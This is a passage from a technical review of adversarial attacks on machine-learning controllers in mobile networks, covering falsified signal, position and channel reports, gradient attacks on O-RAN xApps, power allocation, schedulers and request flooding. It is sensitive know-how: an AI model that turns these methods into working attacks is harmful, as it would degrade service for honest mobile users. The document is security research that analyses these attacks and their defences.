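| RSRP of 20 devices | 20 dB | 22% | 120 |

Only the attack on the neural network's inputs made the xApp worse than the rule it was meant to replace. A phone cannot carry out this attack, which requires access to data inside the RIC or on its way there, such as a hostile xApp might have. The attack is also inherently more powerful, because the attacker can change each input separately and create combinations that no set of radio measurements would produce. However, the limits on attack size use different units, so the 48% and 13% figures are not results for attacks of equal size.

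Keeping the xApp's weights secret gave little protection against an attack with a substitute model. The attacker, who knows the xApp's architecture, trains a neural network of the same design, computes the input changes on this copy and uses them against the real model. The resulting loss was only about 3 percentage points smaller than when the attacker had the real weights. The paper calls this a black-box attack, but an attack that relies on knowing the architecture is usually called grey-box. The owner of an ordinary phone would not normally know the architecture.

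These percentages come from a small sample. In a layout of 50 devices, the 5th percentile is the data rate of the second or third worst-served device, so the results for five layouts depend on about a dozen devices. The difference between 10% and 13% in particular could be due to chance.

### Why total capacity hardly moved

An operator watching the total capacity of the network would have noticed very little, because the attack barely changed it. The reason lies in how the cells share their time. If a cell has n devices with capacities c1 to cn, each device gets its capacity divided by n, and the cell's total is

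(c1 + c2 + ... + cn) / n

A cell's total capacity is the average capacity of its devices. It does not depend on the number of devices, so adding ten devices of average capacity does not change it.

For example, in a network of six cells, each with eight devices and a capacity of 4, every device gets 0.5 and the network delivers 24. If an attack packs 23 devices into one cell and leaves five in each of the others, the network still delivers 24. The devices in the crowded cell now get only 0.17 each, so the coverage rate falls by about two thirds. The other 25 devices get 0.8 each, which raises the median user's rate from 0.5 to 0.8.

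Total throughput would fall noticeably if an attack emptied a cell or moved devices to cells they can barely receive. The xApp's design makes both unlikely. Devices near the centre of a cell stay connected to it, so cells rarely become empty. Cell-edge devices receive their two best cells at nearly the same strength, and a 3 dB difference lowers spectral efficiency by at most 1 bit per second per hertz. The xApp raised total throughput by no more than 10% when it worked properly, so an attack that only undid its work could not reduce the total by much more than that. To spot the attack, an operator would have to monitor the worst-served users or the number of devices in each cell.

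### The strongest-cell rule under noise

The researchers also altered the measurements used by the strongest-cell rule, adding only random noise, and its coverage rate rose. The rule ignores load, so some cells become crowded. Noise makes some devices between two cells choose the other one, and more leave a crowded cell than join it because it has more devices. This spreads the load a little, which the xApp does deliberately. Suppose one cell has 12 devices, its neighbour has 4, and noise moves a quarter of each group. Three devices leave the crowded cell and one joins it, so the cells then have 10 and 6. If each cell has a capacity of 4, shared equally among its devices, each device's share in the crowded cell rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

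*Enhancing O-RAN Security* does not show that the simple rule is safer, because it does not include an attack optimised against that rule. Such an attack would need no neural network or gradient. By raising the target cell's reading by 9 dB and lowering all others by the same amount, an attacker can make every device that receives the target within 18 dB of its strongest cell connect to the target. That would probably include many devices in a hexagon 500 metres across, not just those at the cell edge.

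*Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) also describes rogue-station attacks on conventional handover, which already exploit this weakness. The fixed rule has the advantage of being predictable, since an engineer can calculate in advance which devices an error of a given size could move to another cell, but it has no defence against a well-chosen false measurement.

### From jammed devices to one hostile device

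The RSRP attacks in the study model jamming near devices that report honestly. In the 9 dB experiments, the attacker changes the measurements of all 50 devices, by a separate amount for each device and cell. This would be difficult to carry out. RSRP measures only the power of a cell's reference signal, so a jammer can raise a reading by imitating that signal, but lowering the reading of one chosen cell without disturbing the others is much harder. The attacker would also need transmitters close to many devices and would have to know what each device was measuring to calculate the changes. The experiments with 10 and 20 devices are closer to what a real attacker could manage, though they allow much larger changes.

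A phone that falsifies its own report needs no transmitter and can choose the exact value it reports, higher or lower, but it controls only its own readings. If every device reports four cells, that is 4 values out of 200, compared with 40 in the smaller of the two partial attacks. The study has no result for a single device, and dividing the 15% loss by ten would not give a reliable estimate, because the attack worked by steering several devices into the same cell.

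Under the sharing formula, when one more device joins a cell of eight, roughly the average in these simulations, each of the eight loses a ninth of its rate, or 11%. The loss in the two-cell example was 25% because the cell was small. If four colluding phones joined the cell of eight, each of the eight would lose a third of its rate. The phones must be within range of the cell, and in a real network they would also have to use data, since an idle phone takes up hardly any of the cell's time. This harm lowers the coverage rate only if the worst-served devices are in that cell.

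A hostile phone can also make the xApp treat it as a cell-edge device, wherever it is, by reporting signal strengths within 3 dB of each other for its two best cells. If its readings also meet the conditions for a handover request, it can start a round in which the xApp reassigns other cell-edge devices nearby. Each new round uses the false values. Orhan and colleagues did not design the xApp with hostile devices in mind, and neither they nor the later study measured how much such requests could disturb nearby devices.

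A phone also has no gradient to follow. It could change its report until its serving cell changes, but it would learn only about its own connection, not about the neighbours it wants to harm. The study's optimised attacks are thus closer to an upper limit for the same changes than to a forecast of what a phone would achieve. The researchers also tested two defences, both based on training.

### Attacks on learned handover since 2025

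More recent work shows that much smaller changes can be enough if the attacker times them well. Chakma and Choi (2026), in *RAN-Aware Adversarial Training for Robust Near-RT RIC Handover Control*, attack a controller that decides when a moving phone should change cells. The controller is a bidirectional LSTM, a neural network for sequences, that reads 15 successive observations. Each includes the RSRP of the serving cell and its neighbours, the channel quality indicator, the phone's speed and the load of the cell. The simulation has six neighbouring cells, sites 500 metres apart and phones moving at 2 to 30 metres per second.

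The attack is inactive most of the time. It alters the measurements only when the serving cell's lead over the best neighbour shrinks to roughly the network's handover margin (3 dB in this simulation) plus the size of the permitted change, when a small change can reverse the decision. The attacker takes 20 steps along the model's gradient and corrects the result after each step to keep it physically plausible. RSRP must stay within the standard's range of -140 to -44 dBm, and neither the measurements nor the speed may jump from one moment to the next.

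Changes of up to 2.5 dB raised the share of failed handovers from 20% to 37.3% and cut average throughput by 13%, from 9.3 to 8.1 Mbit/s. Chakma and Choi found that the wrong decisions clustered around the handover margin. Because this attack keeps its values plausible, it is more relevant to a malicious phone than the attack on the Intel xApp, since a network could easily reject values that are out of range or jump around. But the attacker needs full access to the model, which a phone does not have. The controller was also weak to begin with, failing in 20% of handovers without an attack.

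The paper does not compare the neural network with a fixed rule, so it is unknown how much of the damage is specific to the network. A fixed rule would also make mistakes near the boundary, because changing two readings by 2.5 dB each can alter the difference between them by 5 dB, which is more than the 3 dB margin.

*FRAME* (2025), a method for rating threats to machine-learning systems, includes a case on traffic steering in O-RAN. The traffic-steering application looks for devices with unusually poor quality of experience and moves their traffic to improve it. The attacker is a malicious device, or a group of them such as a botnet, that sends manipulated traffic patterns. These patterns produce the quality data that the application uses to make its decisions. The attack is plausible, and unlike the jamming experiments, the case assumes that the attacker controls only devices.

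*Feasible but Not Safe* (Zafari, Mohammadi and Swindlehurst, 2026) studies a related system, in which an access point sends false reports to a graph neural network that assigns users. Sabotage was again easier than selfish gain. The access point could win hardly any extra users by exaggerating its signal, but it could greatly increase the number of unworkable assignments.

*Smooth Handovers via Smoothed Online Learning* (2025) is more optimistic. It proposes a controller that keeps learning during operation and assigns devices by network-wide criteria such as total throughput, while avoiding unnecessary handovers. According to the paper, its performance guarantees hold even if an attacker chooses the random parameters of the network, such as how users move. This would cover a phone whose owner deliberately moves back and forth between cells. Whether the guarantees help against false reports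 is less clear. In the two-cell example, the controller made the best choice for the network as the device reported it, and A's devices still lost a quarter of their data rate.

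## Misleading power allocation and user scheduling

A base station divides a fixed power budget among devices, so a false report that gets one device more power leaves less for the others. Base stations with several antennas also choose which devices to serve at the same time on the same frequencies, a related task called user scheduling. Researchers have attacked learned controllers for both tasks, mostly by falsifying the positions or channel measurements that the controllers use as input.

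### A false gain under a simple rule

Suppose a base station divides 10 W between two devices on separate channels, each with noise of 1. A device whose radio path has gain g then has a signal-to-noise ratio of g × p when the base station gives it power p. If the base station wants both devices to have the same rate, it must make g × p equal for both, which means giving more power to the weaker channel:

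power = 10 W × (1/gain) / (sum of 1/gain over both devices)

Suppose a base station divides 10 W between two devices in proportion to 1/gain. If both gains are 1, each device gets 5 W. If one device falsely reports a gain of 0.25, its 1/gain is 4, so the base station gives it 10 × 4/5 = 8 W and leaves 2 W for the honest device.

| | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Lying device | 5 W, rate log2(6) = 2.58 | 8 W, rate log2(9) = 3.17 |
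| Honest device | 5 W, rate log2(6) = 2.58 | 2 W, rate log2(3) = 1.58 |
| Total rate | 5.17 | 4.75 |

The lying device's link could carry 3.17, but if the base station also sets its transmission speed from the false gain, it sends at only log2(1 + 0.25 × 8) = 1.58, and the lying device loses too. A selfish device would therefore have to reveal its true signal quality when the base station picks the speed. An attacker who only wants to do harm does not need to, because the honest device drops to 1.58 either way.

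Whether a device benefits from overstating or understating its channel gain depends on the allocation rule. Under the rule above, a device that exaggerates its gain receives less power. A rule that maximises the total rate gives more power to stronger channels, so exaggerating would help the device, but only slightly in this example, where claiming a gain of 4 would raise its power from 5 W to 5.4 W.

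### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

Base stations on the same frequencies interfere with each other, so an optimiser has to calculate all their powers together. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) studied neural networks that replace this calculation. Sanguinetti, Zappone and Debbah had published the networks and their training data in 2018.

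The simulated system has four cells, each 250 metres square and containing five devices. Each base station has 100 antennas and a power limit of 500 mW. Having this many antennas, known as massive MIMO, lets it serve all five devices at once on the same frequencies by aiming a separate beam at each. The optimiser searches for the powers that maximise the product of all 20 devices' signal-to-interference-and-noise ratios. Maximising the product protects weak devices, because a single ratio near zero pulls the product towards zero.

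The journal version, *Downlink Power Allocation in Massive MIMO via Deep Learning* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2022), gives two reasons for replacing the optimiser with a neural network. The optimiser's computing time grows quickly with the size of the problem, but its answer must be ready before the devices move. It also needs channel information for every device, whereas the neural network needs only their positions.

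The developers run the optimiser offline on 329,000 random layouts and train the network to reproduce the optimiser's solutions. The input is 40 numbers, two coordinates for each of the 20 devices. The output is the five powers for one cell, plus a sixth number that helps the network learn the limit on their sum.

The optimiser has the 500 mW limit as a constraint, so every answer must meet it. The neural network's last layer can output any number. Its outputs normally stay within the limit because the training examples did, but nothing enforces this.

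### The gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input once:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇L(x))

Here x is the list of true inputs and L is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, in this case the total power in one cell. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient ∇L(x), +1 or -1 for each input, and ε is the largest change allowed. Each input therefore moves by ε in whichever direction increases the total power.

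A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, which may no longer be right further along. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

x_(q+1) = clip(x_q + α × sign(∇L(x_q)))

The step size is α, and the clip function keeps each input within ε of its true value. Manoj and colleagues used 40 steps of 1 centimetre.

Such an attack does more than random noise of the same size because the effects of its shifts add up, while those of random noise mostly cancel. For example, if a shift of ε in any one of the 40 coordinates changes the total power by 1 mW, up or down depending on the shift's direction, an attacker who chooses every direction correctly raises the total by 40 mW. Random directions typically change it by about 6 mW (the square root of 40), as often down as up.

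### Falsified positions

Manoj and colleagues tested two networks, a small one with 6,981 adjustable parameters and a large one with 202,373. They also compared two ways of setting the antenna weights. Maximal-ratio precoding strengthens each device's own signal and ignores the interference this causes. M-MMSE precoding also steers the beams away from other devices, including those in neighbouring cells. The table shows the share of outputs that exceeded the power limit. Without an attack, none did.

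| Network and precoding | Largest shift of each device | Random shifts | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, maximal-ratio | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
| Small, maximal-ratio | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
| Large, maximal-ratio | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Large, maximal-ratio | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| Small, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| Large, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

The large network, which was meant to imitate the optimiser more accurately, was easier to fool. With maximal-ratio precoding, a 14 cm shift affected it as much as a 42 cm shift affected the small network.

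The attack may be less severe than it sounds from the percentages. A base station cannot transmit more than its hardware allows, so an operator would scale an excessive output down. If the powers add up to 520 mW and the limit is 500 mW, multiplying each by 500/520 brings the total within the limit and reduces each device's power by 4%, or only 0.17 dB. The study reports how often the total exceeds the limit, but not by how much or what happens to the data rates, so a success rate of 90% could mean severe disruption or almost none.

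In the journal version, Manoj and colleagues argue that a base station could not detect such shifts, because satellite positions are typically wrong by up to a couple of metres. In one of the 2021 tests, random shifts of 57 cm pushed 22% of the large network's outputs over the limit. Ordinary positioning errors would therefore probably cause frequent violations even without an attacker, so an operator would need a hard cap on the output in any case.

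The attacker in these tests knows the network and the positions of all 20 devices, and can alter every position, for instance by transmitting fake satellite-navigation signals near the devices. The journal version calls this a worst-case assumption. A single malicious device would control only two of the 40 inputs, but it could claim to be anywhere in its cell, not just within half a metre of its true position. Because each cell's network takes the positions of all 20 devices as input, one false position could alter the power in all four cells. The 2021 experiments do not test a single malicious device.

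Hiding the network's weights helped with M-MMSE precoding but not with maximal-ratio precoding. When the researchers calculated the shifts on the small network and applied them to the large one, a 28 cm shift made 25% of outputs infeasible with maximal-ratio precoding, compared with 9% for random shifts. With M-MMSE precoding, both figures were 9%, and at 57 cm the attack produced slightly fewer infeasible outputs than random shifts did.

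An attacker can also succeed without knowing the devices' current positions. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Power Allocation*, Millán Santos, Manoj and colleagues (2021) looked for one fixed pattern of shifts that works on many different layouts. It succeeded in up to 60% of cases when the attacker knew the neural network and up to 40% when the attacker did not. Researchers later noted that an attacker who doesn't know the network needs large shifts, which make the attack easier to notice. Work on defences started soon after the attack was published. For example, *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO* (2022) proposed cleaning the inputs with a denoising network.

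### Falsified channel gains

In *Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Based Power Control in Wireless Communications*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2021) attacked a controller that cannot exceed the base station's power budget. A softmax in its last layer makes the outputs add up to 1, and the base station multiplies them by that budget. The attack can therefore only make the controller divide the power badly.

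The base station serves three devices over 4, 10 or 20 subcarriers (narrow slices of the frequency band). Its neural network takes each device's channel gain on each subcarrier and returns the power for each device on each subcarrier. The goal is to maximize the lowest of the three data rates. The attacker is either a rogue device that reports false gains or an outside transmitter that disturbs the pilot signals the devices use to measure their gains.

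The attacker's changes are limited to a share of the device's total gain. If the gains on four subcarriers add up to 2, a 10% limit allows changes that add up to 0.2, and the attacker can apply the full 0.2 to one subcarrier. Kim and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the allowed change among subcarriers. One uses a formula to find the subcarrier where a lower gain would reduce the device's rate most, and lowers that gain first. The other calculates the gradient through a neural network that the attacker has trained as a stand-in for the base station's, and divides the allowed change in proportion to the gradient.

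The study scores the controller by the lowest data rate it achieves, as a percentage of what the optimiser achieves with the true gains. With four subcarriers, the controller scored 94.45% without an attack and 87.77% when the formula-based attack altered one device's gains with a 10% budget. The attack did not need much precision, since the score was still only 87.84% with errors of up to 20% in the attacker's knowledge of the gains, and 88.67% with errors of up to 20% in carrying out the changes.

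The benchmark, an attack that shrinks the gains by a common factor, did much less damage. This is expected if the controller behaves at all like the rule in the 10 W example, where shrinking both gains equally changes nothing because only their ratio matters. The comparisons did not include random noise.

A loss of under 7 percentage points is also small compared with the effect of ordinary design choices. The same network scored between 84% and 86% with honest inputs when it was trained to minimise common error measures instead of the error in the lowest rate. With 20 subcarriers and honest inputs, the controller scored 83.73%.

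Part of the loss may come from the transmission speed rather than the power, because the simulated base station also picks its speed from the reported gains. If a reported gain is too low, the base station transmits more slowly than the link allows. If it picks a speed that the link cannot carry, the device decodes nothing. The lowest rate is also taken over all devices, including the one whose gains are false, so if that device is the attacker, some of the measured loss may be its own.

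Altering all three devices' gains generally did more damage than altering one device's. A rogue device cannot alter all three through its own reports, and an outside transmitter would have to disturb more channels at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management* (2023), which studies a similar attack on a central resource manager, assumes the attacker needs several antennas, because each can attack only one channel at a time.

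### Hostile devices and a learned scheduler

*FGGM* (Formal Grey-box Gradient Method), by Le, Duong and colleagues (2025), targets a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning. The attackers can see their own channel information but not anyone else's.

In the smaller of the two simulations, a base station with four antennas serves up to four of eight devices in each time slot of one millisecond. The choice matters because the base station tells simultaneous signals apart by their radio paths, and devices with similar paths interfere with each other. Eight devices allow 162 groups of one to four, and 16 devices allow 2,516. A conventional scheduler can calculate a fairness score for each group by adding up, over its devices,

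current rate / average rate so far

and pick the group with the highest sum. This favours devices that have a good channel at the moment or have had little service. Scoring every group takes too long when there are many devices, so the learned scheduler uses a shortcut. One neural network, the actor, proposes a point in an abstract space in which every group has a fixed place. A second, the critic, predicts the return for the 20 groups nearest that point, and the scheduler serves the group with the highest prediction. Both networks use each device's CSI, current rate and average rate.

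The attackers know the weights of both networks. Earlier attacks also assumed that the attacker could overhear the victims' channel reports. Eavesdropping does not work here because the base station measures the paths itself from pilots that the devices transmit, and an attacker in another location receives those pilots over a different path. The hostile devices alter their own pilots so that the base station calculates the CSI they want, or they report false CSI where the wireless network uses reports.

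**What the normaliser reveals.** Inputs to a neural network can have very different sizes, which makes training unstable. Reinforcement-learning systems therefore commonly include an observation normaliser, which rescales each input:

rescaled value = (value - mean) / standard deviation

The normaliser stores the means and standard deviations from training as part of the policy, so anyone with a copy of the policy knows what a typical device's channel looks like. Le and colleagues assume that each victim's values lie within a set number of standard deviations of the mean (1.5 in their main experiments). If the values were normally distributed, about 87% of them would fall within this range. With several values for each of four victims, some will often fall outside it, so the attack is designed for typical victims but not for all possible ones.

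The attackers need false CSI that works for any victims' values within the range. Testing sample values would leave others unchecked, so Le and colleagues borrowed a technique from software verification that calculates limits on a neural network's output for a whole range of inputs.

The units of these networks add up their weighted inputs to a number h and output h if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Suppose h can lie anywhere between -1 and 3. The output then follows a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. The method encloses this bent line between straight ones. The upper line is

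output ≤ 0.75 × h + 0.75

which is exact at both ends of the range and too high in between. At h = 0 it gives 0.75, although the true output is 0. The lower line is either 0 or h. Repeating this for all layers gives an upper and a lower limit on the critic's prediction.

Linear bounds work better than plain ranges because they express each value in terms of the earlier values it depends on. If v lies between 0 and 1, ranges alone give (a + v) - v a range from a - 1 to a + 1. With linear bounds, the two v terms cancel and the result is a.

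The attackers then search for the false CSI that minimizes the upper limit for every group that contains a victim. The true prediction can never exceed this limit, so lowering it makes the scheduler less likely to choose such a group. The limit has a usable gradient, so the search proceeds in small steps, 300 from each of 10 starting points. One attacker does this calculation once and sends the result to the others, and all of them keep using the same values.

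When four of the eight devices were hostile, the attack using formal limits cut the victims' data rate by 70%, from 88.5 to 26.6 megabytes per second. A version that used 100 sampled values instead cut it to 52.3. When eight of 16 devices were hostile, the attack using formal limits cut the victims' data rate by 46%.

A single attacker among 16 devices had a much smaller effect. The paper's list of contributions gives the reduction in the victims' throughput as up to 9.5%, but the results describe this figure as the extra loss compared with random CSI, not with honest behaviour.

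Even random CSI is quite effective. When four of the eight devices sent it, the trained scheduler did no better than one that picks groups at random. An attacker can therefore do much of the damage without a copy of the policy or any calculation. Le and colleagues attribute this to the lack of adversarial training, but false CSI also has a more direct effect. The base station uses the CSI to separate the signals of the devices it has chosen, so one device's false values can degrade another's reception regardless of how the group was chosen.

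The attack clearly beat the sampling method only when the assumed range for the victims was 1.5 standard deviations or less, because the gap between the straight lines and the true output grows with the range. The claim that one set of false values keeps working as victims move is based on runs of 500 slots, or half a second, during which a victim moving at the simulated average speed of 2.8 metres per second covers 1.4 metres.

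How the attackers would obtain the policy is not specified. An attacker without the policy could train a substitute by observing the network, but the substitute would not contain the original normaliser. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) assumes this kind of training for a jammer that learns over time.

In the 16-device simulation, the attack made the data rates much less equal but had no visible effect on the proportional-fairness score, the reward that the scheduler was trained to maximise. An operator who monitored only that score would have missed the attack.

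### Resource allocation in O-RAN

*Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) applies gradient attacks to an xApp that assigns blocks of frequency and time to devices. The xApp uses a policy trained with PPO on data from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator. The test network has four base stations, 40 devices and three slices, which are portions of the network reserved for different kinds of traffic.

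The attacker knows the model and can change each input by at most 0.01. One attack is FGSM. The other, called a policy infiltration attack in the paper, resembles PGD. It takes up to 1,000 small steps and stops as soon as the policy's decision changes.

| Slice | No attack (Mbit/s) | FGSM | Policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video and other broadband | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 |
| Sensors and machines | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
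| Low-latency services | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The loss of about 30% for broadband is the most informative of these figures. The paper's headline loss of 40% for low-latency services is a drop from 0.05 to 0.03, but these values are rounded to two decimals, so the true loss could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%. For the sensor slice, the paper reports losses of 26% and 22%, which are impossible for any values that round to 0.14 and 0.12.

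The abstract also says that the attack degrades packet delivery by up to 77.74%. That number is the share of deliveries that failed during the attack, so it measures the drop from perfect delivery. Without an attack, the delivery rate was 82.58%. Policy infiltration reduced it to 22.26%, a drop of about 60 percentage points, while FGSM reduced it only to 82.01%.

Ergu and colleagues consider fake or compromised devices that broadcast misleading signals and requests, but the attack in their experiment changes the policy's input directly. The paper describes that input as channel information in one place and as the whole state in another. The state includes values such as transmission power, which the base station knows without any report. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss a device could cause from outside. The results also include no test with random noise.

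### What learning adds to an old weakness

*Poisoned Feedback* (Mukherjee and Swindlehurst, 2010) found that malicious users could significantly degrade a conventional multi-antenna system by feeding back false channel state information (CSI). *Impact of Channel State Misreporting on Multi-user Massive MIMO Scheduling Performance* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) examined false CSI reports under a scheduler that serves devices in turn and gives all devices in a group the same signal quality.

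Their analysis follows the same logic as the 10 W example. If K devices have equal channels and m of them claim only a fraction δ of their true gain, each honest device gets

power = total power / (K - m + m/δ)

With two devices, one liar and δ = 0.25, this is 10/(1 + 4) = 2 W, as before. If one of 32 devices lies, claiming a hundredth of its true gain, the divisor rises from 32 to 131 and each honest device keeps 24% of its power. When signals are weak, the data rate is nearly proportional to power, so the honest devices lose about 76% of their rate. Zhang and colleagues put the loss at about 68%, using a simplified formula that leaves out the honest devices' own shares. The percentage loss is smaller when signals are strong.

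Scheduling limits some of this damage. The simulated base station serves eight devices at a time and groups them by reported channel strength, so devices that report very weak channels all end up in the last group. A single malicious device in that group harms the seven honest devices served with it. Eight malicious devices fill the group and harm no honest devices, but a ninth falls into another group and harms the seven honest devices there.

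When the devices' true signal strengths differ, a false report can also change how the devices are grouped. Zhang and colleagues simulated 32 devices in which the four with the strongest channels reported the weakest. The four honest devices grouped with them lost about 68% of their data rate. Twelve others lost more than 18% because they were regrouped with weaker partners, while some devices gained. When ten devices instead sent false values chosen to leave the groups unchanged, the other 22 lost about 18% on average.

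Learned controllers share this weakness. An exact optimiser that receives the false gain of 0.25 correctly solves the problem for that gain and allocates the 8 W, and a neural network that imitated it perfectly would do the same. A better network or more training data would not prevent this error.

The infeasible outputs in the position experiments, by contrast, result from using a learned model. An optimiser never exceeds the power limit, and moving a device by 14 cm hardly changes the average gain of a path tens of metres long, so the optimal powers should hardly change either. Position-based control also gives a dishonest device a new input to falsify, its reported position, which the optimiser does not need because it works from channel information.

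The published results on channel gains and scheduling do not separate the effect of false values from the effect of using a learned controller. Kim and colleagues compare their attacked controller with an optimiser that receives the true gains, and Le and colleagues run their conventional schedulers only with honestly reported CSI. Giving the same false values to learned and conventional controllers would show how much of the 70% loss is due to learning. This test would need little computation in the eight-device simulation, where the exhaustive scheduler has only 162 groups to score.

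## Attacks that unfold over many reports

A phone keeps sending measurement reports while it is connected, so an attacker can spread an attack over many false reports. A series of reports can overcome averaging, build on the controller's earlier decisions and, in some systems, change what the controller learns. It can also trigger a backdoor that someone planted in the policy during training, but that attack first requires access to the training process.

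### What repetition adds

Networks average measurements because single radio readings fluctuate. A simple method gives each new report a weight of one half:

estimate = 0.5 × new report + 0.5 × previous estimate

Suppose a device reports accurately at first, then starts to report a neighbouring cell as weaker than it is. The controller changes its decision once its estimate of that cell's strength is 8.45 dB too low, which was the size of the false reading in the two-cell example. The table shows the error in the estimate, in decibels, for three ways of falsifying the reports.

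| Report | Constant 10 dB lie | One 10 dB lie, then honest reports | Lie that grows by 2 dB per report, up to 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 0.63 | 6.13 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 0.31 | 8.06 |
| 6 | 9.84 | 0.16 | 9.03 |

The constant lie changes the decision at the third report, whereas a single false report would need an error of 16.9 dB to change it. The growing lie needs six reports, but each differs from the previous one by at most 2 dB, so a check that rejects sudden jumps would accept them all. The two-cell network itself is easier to mislead, because an error of 3.7 dB is enough and the constant lie exceeds that in the first report.

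Heavier averaging slows the attack. If each new report had a weight of one eighth, the constant lie would need 14 reports, but the controller would also react more slowly when an honest device moved. The attacker also has to keep lying, because one honest report after the third report brings the error down from 8.75 to about 4.4 dB, and the controller may then reverse its decision.

The controller's decisions change the conditions under which it makes later ones. For example, moving a device from one cell to another changes the load on both. A base station that grants a request may commit resources for some time, so one request can shut out later ones.

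Some controllers also keep learning during operation. The poor results an attacker causes then affect what they learn about which actions work, which can keep influencing their decisions after the attack ends.

### The attacker's decision problem

Choosing a good series of reports is itself a sequential decision problem, and an attacker can apply reinforcement learning to it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set this out for two agents that share an environment. The next state depends on the current state s and on both agents' actions:

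next state ~ T(s, attacker's action, victim's action)

If the victim's policy is fixed, its action depends only on the state and chance. The attacker can then treat the victim as part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into a single-player decision problem. The attacker looks for the policy that maximizes its own return.

The attacker can learn from what happens after each action, so it does not need the victim's weights or a gradient through the victim's neural network. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it. Orhan and colleagues froze their connection manager in the same way. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attacks by one team of agents on another, also starts by assuming a frozen victim but finds that the attack can work without this assumption.

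A phone that attacks cell association has four kinds of action: it chooses what values to report, which reports to withhold, how to move and what traffic to generate. It observes its own radio measurements, serving cell and data rate. The reward is harder to define, because an attacker who wants to harm the neighbours cannot see their data rates. In a rate-fair cell, where all devices get the same rate, it could use its own rate. In a cell that shares time equally, it can learn at most how many devices are competing for the cell from its own rate.

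*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in computer games and driving simulations. Its attackers cannot see the victims' rewards, so they score visible signs of failure instead, such as damage to the victims or delays in their task. They use a neural network for sequences to estimate this score from the part of the environment they can observe.

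Training would also take a phone a long time. Gleave and colleagues trained each of their attackers for 20 million steps, which would take a phone 23 days at ten reports per second, and the network would change in the meantime. An attacker would more likely train in a simulator and hope that the result carried over to the real network.

### A phone that tries until the network moves it

Habler and colleagues describe a phone that uses trial and error to attack a chain of xApps for traffic steering. One xApp collects measurements, and another checks every 10 milliseconds for devices with unusually poor service. A third predicts the service that such a device would get in each nearby cell, and the traffic-steering xApp decides whether to move the device.

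The hostile phone has good service but alters its signal so that the system classifies the service as poor. It then checks which cell is serving it, the only result it can see. If the cell hasn't changed, the phone adjusts its signal and tries again until the network moves it. The goal is to waste resources, since every false alarm makes the system analyse another device and perhaps carry out a handover. Many false alarms may also lead the operator to ignore real ones.

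Habler and colleagues tested only the classifier, which sorts signals into excellent, good, average and poor. They did not run this loop because their early O-RAN software release lacked the xApp for predicting service and came with a fixed set of simulated data. The classifier is a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

They attacked the classifier with HopSkipJump, which needs only the classifier's decisions. It starts with one poor and one excellent signal and searches between them for the point where the classification changes. It then uses further queries to estimate how to adjust the signal. In the one example the paper shows, the classifier rated the resulting signal as poor, although it was excellent by the thresholds experts had set when labelling the data.

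This shows that the classifier makes exploitable mistakes, but they would be harder for a phone to find. In the experiment, the attacker saw the classifier's answer to every query. A phone sees only which cell serves it, and that can stay the same even when the classification changes many times. The attack also started from two signals in the training data, which a phone does not have. Finally, the classifier's inputs include measurements that a phone can influence only indirectly, such as the cell's use of radio resources.

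The paper also describes a slower attack, but again does not run it. Developers retrain traffic-steering models on data from the network, so manipulated signals and the resulting misclassifications could enter the training data and later affect honest users.

### A trained sender of fake requests

Of the trained attackers in published experiments, the one most like a hostile phone sends fake requests for service. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulates this attack on a base station with 11 resource blocks, which are portions of the frequency band. Each request is for some blocks for up to 10 time slots and has a priority from 1 to 5. The base station's reward is the total priority of the requests it serves.

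Three honest users each send a request in half of the slots on average, and the attacker sends fake requests at the same rate, always with the highest priority. The attacker senses how many blocks are free, decides how many to ask for and receives a reward for each fake request that the base station serves. It uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with a score for every action in every state. The base station uses either Q-learning or one of three fixed rules.

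| How the base station chooses requests | Reward from honest users, no attack | During the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,786 | 523 | 71% |
| Highest immediate reward | 1,422 | 653 | 54% |
| First come, first served | 1,416 | 429 | 70% |
| Random choice | 1,318 | 483 | 63% |

The learned controller did best without an attack, but under attack it did worse than the rule that chooses the highest immediate reward. Shi and Sagduyu explain that Q-learning takes future rewards into account, so when high-priority fake requests keep arriving, it tends to reserve resources for them instead of serving honest requests of lower priority. Learning therefore made this attack somewhat worse, but the fixed rules also lost more than half of their reward from honest users.

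The base station's total reward, which includes the fakes, rose by 45%. An operator who watched only that figure would think the controller was doing unusually well.

Training the attacker mattered less than its choice of priority. An untrained attacker that always asked for a single block reduced the honest users' reward to 614, not far from the trained attacker's 523. Asking for random numbers of blocks reduced it only to 1,630. The trained attack also depended on its request rate, and at a fifth of that rate it reduced the honest users' reward by 11%.

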